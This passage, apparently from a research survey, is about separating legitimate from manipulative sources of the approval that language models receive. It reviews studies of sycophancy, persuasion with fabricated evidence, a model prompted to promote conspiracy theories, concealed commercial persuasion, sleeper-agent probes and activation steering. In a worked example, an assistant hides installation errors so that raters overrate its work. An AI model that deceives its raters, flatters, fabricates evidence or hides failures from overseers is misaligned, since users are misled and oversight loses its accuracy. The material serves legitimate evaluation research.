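They prove that the method is unbiased under two conditions. The first is that the editor's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Spelling corrections satisfy this, but edits to flattery may not. An editor who adds praise may also soften a criticism, and one who removes praise may not sharpen it again. The softening would then appear in only one of the two versions, and the method would attribute its effect to praise.

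The second condition is that the side effects change the score by the same amount whether or not the response contains praise. If raters discount praise in polished writing, double rewriting measures the value of praise in polished writing, and the model may not write that way. Reber and colleagues also concede that judging whether a rewrite is good enough is ultimately subjective. They tested the method only on automatic scorers, but the same subtraction would work with average ratings from people.

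Edits that change the tone too little cause a more predictable error. Suppose the new tone comes through in 80% of the responses that should have it and in 10% of those that shouldn't, and that approval differs by 7 points between the two groups. The effect of tone is then 7 / (0.8 − 0.1) = 10 points. *Bounding the approximate interventionist direct effect using causal mediation analysis* derives this rule for a treatment that only partly controls the component of interest. The usual estimate of the direct effect can't exceed the component's true effect in magnitude, so an incomplete edit understates the effect of tone. The rule assumes that the edit's success is unrelated to the response's substance, so it would fail if, for instance, warm edits succeeded more often on responses that contain good news.

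### A rewrite that keeps the verdict

*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to editing tone alone. It studies conversational receptiveness, which means showing willingness to engage with a view one doesn't share, for example by acknowledging the other person's perspective or pointing out common ground. The material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Every response in the experiment told the poster that they were in the wrong.

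A language model rewrote each response to be more receptive while keeping that verdict. The researchers showed 200 participants five posts each, drawn from a set of 100. A person had written the original response to half of the posts, and a model had written the rest. Participants saw the original and the rewrite side by side in random order, without labels. They rated the quality of each on a seven-point scale, and marked on a scale from −2 to +2 which one the writer would be more likely to listen to.

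| Effect of the receptive rewrite | Human originals | Model originals |
|---|---|---|
| Receptiveness, in standard deviations of human comments | +2.70 | +2.20 |
| Length | +6.5 words | −0.6 words |
| Quality rating (95% interval) | +1.50 (1.33 to 1.67) | +0.13 (0.02 to 0.24) |
| Quality rating, adjusted for length | +1.51 | +0.14 |
| Writer more likely to listen | +1.00 | +0.24 |

Because the verdict stayed the same, a wish to see the writer let off can't easily explain these gains. In 62% of cases, participants had already said the writer was in the wrong. In those cases, the rewrite raised the quality of human responses by 1.66 points. The gain for model responses was 0.12, with an interval that just included zero.

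The difference between 1.50 and 0.13 is the most useful result for separating the sources of an approval gain. Extra courtesy seems to win much less approval when a response is already courteous. Model responses were already 1.4 standard deviations more receptive than human ones, and the preference for a rewrite fell by 0.35 points on the listening scale for each standard deviation of receptiveness in the original. That would account for 0.49 of the 0.76-point gap between the two columns on that scale, although the slope partly reflects the difference between human and model text.

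Side effects of the editing may also account for some of the gap. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rewrote the human comments, replacing Reddit users' prose with a model's. Each model rewrote its own responses, with a lighter set of instructions. Isley and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may differ in fluency as well as receptiveness. They compared originals with single rewrites, without the double rewriting that corrects for such side effects, so some of the 1.50 points may reflect better prose.

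The rewrites may also have changed the substance slightly. In the larger collection of human comments, an automatic judge rated 97.9% of rewrites as keeping the verdict, and the researchers screened the experimental items by hand. But the automatic check counted a softened verdict as unchanged, so a reader who preferred the rewrite may have been responding partly to a milder judgement.

The participants were also bystanders who read kind messages written to strangers. They weren't being flattered themselves, so the experiment measures how much third parties value courtesy. Their position is closer to a paid rater's than to a user's.

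The same rewrites show that automatic flattery scores can rise when a response becomes more courteous but still disagrees. Isley and colleagues scored responses on four common indicators of sycophancy, including validation and positivity. Rewriting human comments to be more receptive raised these scores sharply, although nearly all the rewritten comments still told the recipient that they were in the wrong. An evaluator who used such a score as the mediator would count courteous disagreement as flattery, even though most criteria for manipulation treat that disagreement as legitimate.

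### Prompts that change several things at once

Instructing a model to behave differently is easier than editing its responses, but it gives less control. Isley and colleagues compared the two methods. They measured deference by giving a model the same conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once as a story about "Person A". A score of 0.5 means the model was equally lenient in both cases, and a higher score means it favoured the user.

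| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Instructed to be receptive | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Answered first, then revised for receptiveness | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The score is 0.5 plus half the difference between how often the model was softer on the user and how often it was softer on Person A. For Claude, the instruction therefore changed that difference from −6 to +12 percentage points. Asking for a different tone changed the verdicts, but when the model settled its answer before revising, the verdicts barely changed and receptiveness still rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini.

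The personas in Naveed and Fain's experiment came from instructions of the first kind. In the discussion study, after statistical adjustment, participants rated the objective persona lower than the uninstructed model by 0.78 points out of 5 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. All four personas scored between 53% and 54.4% on a general knowledge test without user pressure, so the instructions didn't change how much the model knew.

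The personas changed several kinds of behaviour by different amounts. In benchmark tests, the mildly and strongly sycophantic personas both validated users in 94% of responses, but the strongly sycophantic one accepted the user's framing more often (72% against 59%) and was far less accurate under pressure (8.7% against 44.7%). Moving from one persona to the next therefore doesn't add a fixed amount of flattery, and no regression on the four group averages could separate the effects of these behaviours.

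In a second study, 198 other participants drafted two emails, asked a persona for feedback and revised their drafts. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a 0-to-5 scale, with no detectable difference in final quality between personas. Participants added about 15 words with the objective persona and 7 with the mildly sycophantic one. These results give no sign that the objective persona's help was so much worse that it deserved its low ratings in the discussion study, but they come from a different task.

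Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, varied the prompt by decision rather than by participant. Their 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. For each task, people first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned no chat, a chat with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with one prompted to make them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each person experienced all three conditions, so differences between generous and harsh raters could not distort the comparison.

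The ordinary assistant was already sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Even so, it brought people with opposite leanings 0.216 standard deviations closer together. The more sycophantic assistant brought them only 0.033 standard deviations closer, which was indistinguishable from no effect. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected a sycophantic assistant to push people further apart.

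The experiment also varied the underlying model at random, so it contains a real approval gain from replacing an older model with a newer one:

| Change | Usefulness (1–5) | Enjoyment (1–5) | Wanted the same chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sycophantic prompt | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.3 points |

Participants slightly preferred the less sycophantic prompt, although the evidence on wanting the same chatbot again was weak (p < 0.10). This does not establish that flattery lowers approval, because the more sycophantic prompt changed several things at once. It raised the share of supporting considerations to 77% and made the assistant agree and flatter more, but also state fewer facts and give the right answer less often. People may have liked the praise but disliked getting less information, and the ratings measure only the combined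 effect. In the decision data, the share of supporting arguments was a better predictor than flattery of how far people's choices converged, but that comparison is correlational.

The first row of the table also can't explain the second. The prompt made both models more sycophantic than any of the 102 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, so its effect is weak evidence about the smaller difference in sycophancy between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. An evaluator would need to know how people rate GPT-5.2's substance when it is written in GPT-4o's tone.

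All three experiments fit the idea that extra warmth brings diminishing returns, since an assistant explicitly told to be sycophantic also did no better than an ordinary one. An evaluator therefore can't take the effect of flattery measured in one study and multiply it by the amount of flattery a new model added. The edit has to change the old model's actual tone to the new model's.

Prompts have the advantage of changing the assistant's replies before the user responds to them. Each user message depends on the reply before it, so if someone edits a finished transcript, the user might not have said the same things in response to the edited replies. Conlon and Schwardmann partly avoid this problem when measuring sycophancy by also scoring the assistant's first replies to 60 standard opening messages. For measuring approval of whole conversations, the closest substitute for a clean edit is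 probably a prompt that makes the model draft an answer and then revise it at each turn.

### A protocol for a full decomposition

A study that divided an approval gain between pathways would combine these designs. It would use single responses to prompts whose answers a key or an expert can settle, including some in which the user states a mistake. The preparation has four steps:

1. The evaluator states a criterion for manipulation. The arms below use trickery, so unearned praise and fabricated evidence count as manipulative.
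2. Both models answer each prompt several times, and the evaluator pairs old and new responses at random.
3. An editor lists the claims, reasons and conclusion of each response, then writes every version from that list. This settles the substance before the editor touches the tone.
4. Checkers who don't know the arm compare each version with its list, including how firmly it states the conclusion. Other checkers guess which model's tone it has. If one version fails, the evaluator drops the prompt from every arm, so that all arms keep the same prompts.

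Each rater then judges one randomly chosen version of any prompt.

| Arm | What raters see | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The old and new models' original responses | 2 minus 1 is the total effect |
| 3 and 4 | The same responses, rewritten with substance and tone unchanged | 4 minus 3 is the total effect in rewritten text; 3 minus 1 and 4 minus 2 are the effects of rewriting |
| 5 | New substance in the old tone | 4 minus 5 is the contribution of tone with the new substance; 5 minus 3 is the contribution of substance in the old tone |
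| 6 | Old substance in the new tone | 6 minus 3 is the contribution of tone with the old substance; 4 minus 6 is the contribution of substance in the new tone |
| 7 and 8 | Arms 3 and 4 without unearned praise | 8 minus 7 is the gain when neither model flatters |
| 9 and 10 | Arms 7 and 8 without fabricated evidence | 10 minus 9 is the gain when neither model flatters or invents evidence |
| 11 and 12 | Arms 3 and 4 with the offer of a fact-check, plus a question about the rater's belief | A range for the part through belief, among raters whom the offer moves |

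Suppose approval is 60% in arm 1 and 72% in arm 2, and arms 3 to 6 have the four percentages in the earlier table. The gain is 12 points for the original responses and 11 for the rewritten ones, because rewriting raised approval of the old model's responses by 2 points and of the new model's by 1. Tone accounts for 4 or 5 of the 11 points, and substance for the other 6 or 7.

Suppose the gain falls from 11 points to 9 in arms 7 and 8, and to 6 in arms 9 and 10. Then 6 points remain when neither model can flatter or invent sources. This is a controlled direct effect, with both tricks fixed at none. Removing the tricks from the new model alone would exaggerate their role in the gain if the old model used them too. The sizes of the two drops, 2 points and then 3, may also depend on which trick is removed first.

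The surviving 6 points may not all be legitimate. Some may come from wrong answers that match what raters already believe, such as recommending antibiotics for flu. The evaluator can look for these by splitting the comparison of arms 9 and 10 according to the answer key. The key also lets the evaluator calculate a figure for regulators without collecting more ratings. On prompts the old model got wrong, arms 3 and 6 show the same wrong answer in two tones, so the difference between them measures how much the new tone helps a wrong answer win approval.

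With approval near 70%, about 4,000 independent ratings per arm would give a margin of about plus or minus 2 points on the difference between two arms. Comparing two gains involves four arms and widens the margin to nearly 3 points, so the losses of 2 and 3 points above would be barely detectable. Twelve arms of that size need 48,000 ratings, roughly a third of the votes the French arena supplied for the analysis of style control. An evaluator who can collect only 16,000 ratings should run arms 3 to 6, which separate tone from substance and give every version the same editing.

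## Persuasion and the beliefs of raters

Good evidence and fabricated evidence both raise approval by changing what raters believe, so an evaluator can't classify this whole pathway as legitimate or as manipulative. The right label depends on what changed the belief and whether the change made it more accurate.

A response can also win approval without changing what the rater believes about the subject. It may match a misconception the rater already holds, or leave out something the rater can't check.

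### True and false evidence

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each participant to talk with a language model that argued for or against it. An automatic fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and with instructions that allowed it to lie. The model raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. These effects did not differ significantly in size, even though 26.5% of the model's checked claims were false when it argued for a theory and 11.8% were false when it argued against. Debunking was more effective only at producing very large changes in belief: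 16% of participants moved at least 40 points away from the theory, while 7% moved that far towards it.

Participants also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84). These ratings are the closest measure of approval in the experiments. However, a composite rating pooled over all four experiments favoured the model that argued against the theories, so this preference may not be general. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation.

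People seem to be poor at noticing false evidence as they read it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and human persuaders discuss British policy with members of the public. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A rater who rewards a response for being informative may therefore be rewarding false information.

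There is less evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told one model to use fabricated information and found no significant gain in persuasion. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test.

The same study found that selecting for persuasion can make a model less accurate. The researchers trained a reward model to predict changes in belief and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

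### Beliefs that raters already hold

A response that recommends antibiotics for flu can win approval from raters who already think antibiotics cure flu. How much approval it wins depends on how many such raters there are. Suppose that two possible answers have these approval rates:

| | Raters with the misconception | Other raters |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends antibiotics | 80% | 30% |
| Advises against antibiotics | 40% | 80% |

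If 60% of raters hold the misconception, the wrong advice gets 60% approval and the right advice gets 56%, so a new model that switches to the wrong advice gains 4 points. If only 30% of raters hold it, the wrong advice gets 45% and the right advice gets 68%, so the same switch lowers approval by 23 points.

The mediator here is the fit between the response and the misconception about flu, not the misconception itself. An evaluator could first ask raters what they believe, then compare how those who hold the misconception and those who don't judge the same response. But these groups may differ in other ways, such as how much they know about medicine. A better test would teach a randomly chosen half of the raters the facts about flu beforehand and measure how much smaller the approval gain is among them.

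Raters also have beliefs about the source. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) pooled three experiments in which a model tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a further 2.1-point drop in belief. But the conversations still lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average. The experiments did not randomise trust, and it seems to explain only a modest part of the effect.

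### What raters can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what a model did. In their theory, raters judge the model's work by its apparent value, which is the value they expect it to have given what they can see and what they believe about the rest. Their judgement can be wrong in either direction:

```
overestimation error  = max( 0, apparent value − true value )
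underestimation error = max( 0, true value − apparent value )
```

The researchers define two failures by comparing a model's behaviour with a reference, for which they use the truly best behaviour:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error and the average apparent value are both higher than under the reference.
- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower than under the reference, but so is the true value. The model gives raters a more accurate picture at too high a cost.

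Lang and colleagues prove that, if what happened fully determines what raters see, a model with the highest possible apparent value but not the highest true value must show at least one of these failures. The failures are judged relative to a model with the highest true value but not the highest apparent value.

In one example, an assistant is supposed to install graphics software, and the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log, just as if the assistant had never tried. The rater has to guess which happened.

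The following values are invented. Installation succeeds half the time. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know to fix it, and not attempting the installation is worth 0. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure.

| | Errors shown | Errors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a success | 6 | 6 |
| True value of a failure | −5 | −7 |
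| Apparent value of a failure | −5 | −3.5 |
| Average true value | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average apparent value | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Hiding errors lowers the true value by 1 and raises the apparent value by 0.75, so it is deceptive inflation. The assistant can do this without saying anything false, so fact-checking its output would not catch it.

The incentive to hide errors depends on the rater's prior belief. A rater who assigns probability p to a hidden failure values an empty log at −7p. A visible failure is valued at −5, so the empty log looks better whenever p is below about 0.71. In simulations, Lang and colleagues found that the trained assistant stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

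More suspicion isn't always better. Suppose that installation succeeds only 10% of the time and p is 0.9. The assistant should then leave the software alone, which is worth 0, but the resulting empty log appears to be worth −6.3. Attempting the installation with errors shown has an average value of −3.9, both actual and apparent. RLHF would therefore favour a pointless attempt, which is overjustification.

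An evaluator can measure this route by randomly choosing which raters see the full record. In the table, hiding errors gains 0.75 among raters who see only the log and would lose 1 among raters who see the full record, so the missing information accounts for a difference of 1.75.

### The gap between approval of correct and wrong answers

Where an answer key exists, the tracking score can serve as a simple diagnostic of persuasion. It equals the change in the approval gap, which is the approval rate for correct answers minus the rate for wrong ones. In the worked example, the gap narrows from 40 points to 30. The gap also has a practical meaning. If half of the answers are correct, the raters' error rate is

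```
error rate = (100 − approval gap) / 2
```

so the narrower gap means that raters judge 35% of such answers wrongly instead of 30%.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment with a general reward model, about half of the answers were correct. The raters' error rates imply that the approval gap shrank from about 18 points to about 4.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct answers on a quiz with two options per question. Each quiz taker chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who was paid for successful persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the type of persuader and whether the persuader argued for the right or wrong answer to each question. Choosing the recommended answer is a form of approval.

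| Persuader | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 85% | 35% | 50 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 46% | 43 points |

Claude was more persuasive than human persuaders whether it argued for right or wrong answers, but its advantage was larger for wrong answers. The gap in persuasiveness between right and wrong answers was about 7 points narrower for Claude than for humans, with a rough margin of error of 5 points if the two differences are treated as independent.

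This narrowing doesn't prove that Claude was especially good at defending wrong answers, because people who took the quiz alone already got 70% right, which left correct advice less room to help, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Odds are less sensitive to this ceiling. The odds of following correct advice were about 10.5 times the odds of following wrong advice with human persuaders, and about 9.3 times with Claude.

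In the worked example, the narrowing disappears on this scale. The old model's approval rates of 80% and 40% are odds of 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, and the new model's 90% and 60% are odds of 9 to 1 and 3 to 2. For both models, the first odds are 6 times the second. Anything that multiplied the odds of approval by 2.25 for every answer would produce the same change, and a more attractive layout might do that. Raters do make more mistakes afterwards, so the narrower gap is a reasonable sign of harm, but it isn't evidence that the persuasion worked better on wrong answers.

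The diagnostic can fail more badly when the mix of mistakes changes. Suppose that an old model answers 100 questions:

1. It gets 50 right, and raters approve 80% of these. It makes 25 obvious mistakes, of which they approve 20%, and 25 subtle ones, of which they approve 60%. Average approval of wrong answers is 40%, so the gap is 40 points.
2. The new model corrects all the obvious mistakes and changes nothing else. Raters approve 80% of the corrected answers, as they do other correct ones.
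3. Only the subtle mistakes remain, so approval of wrong answers is now 60% and the gap is 20 points.

The gap has halved even though no response has become more persuasive, and the whole approval gain comes from better answers. To avoid this false alarm, an evaluator should compare the two models on the same wrong answers. The quiz did this by fixing in advance which answer each persuader had to defend.

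The diagnostic can also miss manipulation, for example when a model attaches fabricated citations only to its correct answers. Its result may change during a rating session. Over the ten quiz questions, compliance with Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 points per question, while compliance with its correct advice did not decline significantly. People appeared to become warier after catching the model in an error. Raters who judge many responses from one model may learn in the same way, so an evaluator should vary the order of responses and check whether the gap changes over time.

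### Mediation studies of persuasion

Liu and colleagues also tried to explain why Claude was more persuasive than people. They measured the word count and emotional tone of the persuaders' messages, and their use of hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximisers such as "completely". In a model with all five features as mediators, Claude's advantage was about 7.9 points, of which 6.2 were mediated by these features and 1.7 were not. The combined indirect effect of 6.2 points narrowly missed statistical significance.

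Only maximisers had a significant indirect effect of their own, at 1.4 points, or about 18% of the total. This estimate is Claude's extra use of maximisers multiplied by the associated rise in compliance.

The researchers randomised the persuader but not the wording. Claude may have written "definitely" more often on questions where it also had a better argument, so the argument may explain the effect. The 1.4-point estimate also combines cases where the confidence supported the right answer with cases where it supported the wrong one, so even if it is causal, it measures the effect of confident language rather than of manipulation.

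A later experiment with DeepSeek v3 shows why a small total effect can be misleading. The model's overall effect on compliance, relative to human persuaders, was indistinguishable from zero. But the five language features together raised compliance by an estimated 3.2 points, while everything else about its messages lowered it by 4.6 points. Maximisers again had a positive effect. This comparison is weaker than the one with Claude because the human persuaders came from the first experiment and the researchers had not randomised people between the two experiments.

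The finding about maximisers may not generalise. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations about policy, AI models used fewer maximisers and boosters than human persuaders. Adjusting for these words and for hedges did not reduce the models' persuasive advantage.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) applied mediation analysis to shopping. Participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly sponsored. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book.

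Concealment made the chatbot 20.5 points less persuasive. To help explain the drop, a language model coded each conversation for eleven strategies, such as personalising a recommendation or adding caveats about rival books. In the mediation analysis, changes in these strategies accounted for 11.8 of those points. The strategies most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book were casting doubt on the alternatives and describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. Outright fabrication was rare.

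Within each of two studies, the researchers randomised the sponsored books, the underlying model, and the shopping condition, but not the strategies, which the chatbot chose during the conversation. A customer already inclined to take advice might have prompted more personalisation and also been easier to persuade. Salvi and colleagues therefore describe the strategy coefficients as associations. The 20.5-point difference is also less certain than it looks, because the open and concealed versions were tested in separate studies about two weeks apart.

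The shopping study also came close to applying the criterion of whether people object to an influence once they learn about it. Participants chose between keeping their book and taking $1, both before and after learning which books were sponsored. Before the disclosure, 30% to 39% kept the book, depending on the condition. Afterwards, that share fell by about 5 points in the conditions with active persuasion, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. Among people who had used the search page, it fell by only 1.2 points, which was not significant. By this criterion, most of the persuasion was acceptable, though people may stand by a choice because they have already made it.

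### Switching off the evidence

To test whether persuasion works through evidence, removing factual argument from a conversation is more direct than coding the argument afterwards. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues randomly varied the instructions given to a model that was trying to talk people out of conspiracy theories.

| Instructions to the model | Fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
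| Persuade with reasons and evidence | 10.9 points |
| Inform instead of persuading | 11.6 points |
| Persuade, but as briefly as possible | 13.8 points |
| Persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 points |

Without evidence, the model lost about two-thirds of its effect. Telling it to inform instead of persuade lowered its rapport score by more than one standard deviation but did not detectably reduce its effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points or more, so rapport may still have had a small effect.

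When instructed to avoid facts, the model also cited fewer sources, told many more stories and appealed more to empathy. The 7-point loss is therefore the effect of replacing evidence with stories and appeals to empathy, not of removing evidence alone.

Costello and colleagues also used a mediation model with five kinds of strategy. They estimated that the missing facts and rebuttals reduced persuasion by 11 points, which is more than the total difference between the two conditions. Either something else about the conversations without facts made them more persuasive, or the estimate is too high. The experimental comparison is more reliable because the researchers randomised the instructions but not the strategies.

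These results are about belief, but Hackenburg and colleagues also measured something close to approval. They randomly assigned some participants to an AI persuader limited to a human debater's message length and writing speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without these limits, and its effect on opinions was 4.2 points smaller. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned were each about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood were only 6 or 7 points lower.

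This suggests that supplying information raises approval as well as changing minds. But the restriction changed length and speed along with the number of claims. It's also unclear how much information people need, since the brief version in *Just the Facts* contained about a third fewer claims than the standard one and wasn't detectably less persuasive.

Neither experiment separates honest evidence from fabricated evidence. Costello and colleagues came closest in their third experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, where they told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

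| | Lying allowed | Truthful arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief when arguing against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |

The instruction to be truthful reduced the model's ability to mislead by more than half, with little, if any, loss in its ability to correct. The two columns come from separately recruited groups, so the researchers randomised the side the model argued for but not the instruction. Part of the drop came from refusals. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the truthful model did not do so, and it often argued against the theory instead. When it complied, its effect was 64% as large as when it could lie.

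Even the most accurate quarter of these conversations raised belief by about 5 points, so much of the remaining effect probably came from true statements that the model selected to mislead. To detect this, checkers would need to know what the response left out as well as whether each claim was true.

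## Finding the pathways inside language models and reward models

A language model computes its response from activations, the numbers that its internal components pass to one another. Researchers can overwrite these numbers while the model runs, so they can apply mediation analysis to its activations as well as its text. If flattery is represented separately in the activations, a developer could reduce it and measure how much approval the model loses. Researchers have done several parts of this experiment, but apparently never the whole experiment.

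### Copying activations from one run to another

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model. Given the words "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The change of word is the treatment and the ratio is the outcome.

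The mediator is a component of the network, such as a single neuron or an attention head (a part that moves information between words). To measure how much of the effect passes through it, a researcher takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the "man" prompt and record the component's activation.
2. Run the model on the "nurse" prompt, but overwrite the component's activation with the recorded one and let everything after it recompute.
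3. Compare the new ratio with the ratio from an ordinary "nurse" run.

The proportional change is the natural indirect effect. Write y(w, z) for the ratio when the prompt contains the word w and the component has activation z, and z(w) for the activation that w normally produces. Then

```
indirect effect = y( nurse, z(man) ) / y( nurse, z(nurse) ) − 1
direct effect   = y( man, z(nurse) ) / y( nurse, z(nurse) ) − 1
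```

Both formulas contain a hybrid outcome, which the researcher can compute here by running the same prompt through the same model under different interventions. The calculation therefore doesn't need cross-world independence. In one version of GPT-2, copying the activations of 10 attention heads had as much effect as copying all 144.

Mediation through a human rater differs from mediation inside a model because researchers can't reset a rater's beliefs and repeat the rating. The outcomes also differ: Vig and colleagues' experiment measures the model's output, whereas an approval gain also depends on how raters judge that output.

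Vig and colleagues' treatment was a change to the prompt, whereas the treatment behind an approval gain is a change to the model. Copying a component's activation from a new model into an old one makes sense only if the component does the same job in both. That is plausible for one model before and after a round of training, but not for two models with different designs.

### Separate directions for agreement and praise

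A layer is one stage of a model's computation, and its activations at any moment form a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Responses that contain praise have one average position in this space and responses without it have another. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and adding some of it to the activations, which researchers call steering, should make the model praise more:

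```
w = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

steered activation = original activation + α · w
```

A negative α weakens the behaviour. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, automated this approach to monitor and adjust character traits, including sycophancy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, object that such work treats sycophancy as a single trait. They looked for separate directions for three behaviours:

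- **Sycophantic agreement:** the model repeats a user's wrong claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5.
- **Genuine agreement:** the model repeats a user's correct claim.
- **Praise:** the model compliments the user, whether or not the claim is correct.

The experiment used only simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. This ruled out ignorance as the reason the model agreed with a suggested answer.

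In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement had almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. (A value of 1 means the directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles.) By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

Steering along the directions changed behaviour. The table gives the average change in each behaviour's frequency, in percentage points, across all the layers where Vennemeyer and colleagues intervened.

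| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is encouraging for separating legitimate from manipulative approval. A model can say "Yes, you're right" and win the same approval whether or not the user is right, but its activations differ between the two cases. A developer might be able to reduce the model's agreement with users who are wrong without making it contradict users who are correct.

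The separation was less clean on harder questions, where Vennemeyer and colleagues didn't check what the model knew. On these questions, steering sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other, and the ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9. The researchers derived the praise direction from compliments they had inserted into responses, without distinguishing deserved praise from flattery. Weakening it would presumably also remove accurate compliments, such as praise for a well-argued essay.

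Even sycophantic agreement may have more than one internal representation. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in to a user's factual error with adopting a user's opinion after first staying neutral. The directions for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering with separate directions reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for one combined direction. An evaluator therefore has to find the directions separately in each model. Baez and colleagues also warn that their examples may differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, which would contaminate the directions.

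### Probes for misleading answers

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model's behaviour from its activations. A probe that detected misleading answers would help an evaluator find the manipulative pathway without an answer key.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had seemed close to this in 2024. They tested a probe on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. They took the probe's direction from the difference between answering "yes" and "no" to questions like "Are you a helpful AI?" The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one.

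Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on a model from their own study, which had learned through RLHF to win approval for wrong answers. They replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, searched over layers and training settings, and reported the best result. The probe still worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

One explanation is that a sleeper agent has two modes and a trigger that switches between them, so the modes should be easy to tell apart in its activations. A model trained by RLHF may produce its wrong answers in the same way as its right ones. If nothing inside the model represents an answer as wrong, a probe has no deception signal to find. For example, a model that shares the rater's mistake about antibiotics would give an answer that fits the rater's belief without representing it as wrong.

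A failed probe doesn't prove the signal is absent, because a better probe might find it. But Vennemeyer and colleagues got their clearest results on questions where the model demonstrably knew the answer, so internal methods will probably work better on agreement that goes against a model's knowledge than on persuasive errors that neither the model nor the human can recognise.

### When graders and users want different things

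A model may flatter because training reinforced the habit, or because it has learned what graders reward and acts on that knowledge. It is hard to tell which is the cause by looking at ordinary responses, but the model's behavior should change differently in each case when it gets new information about the grader.

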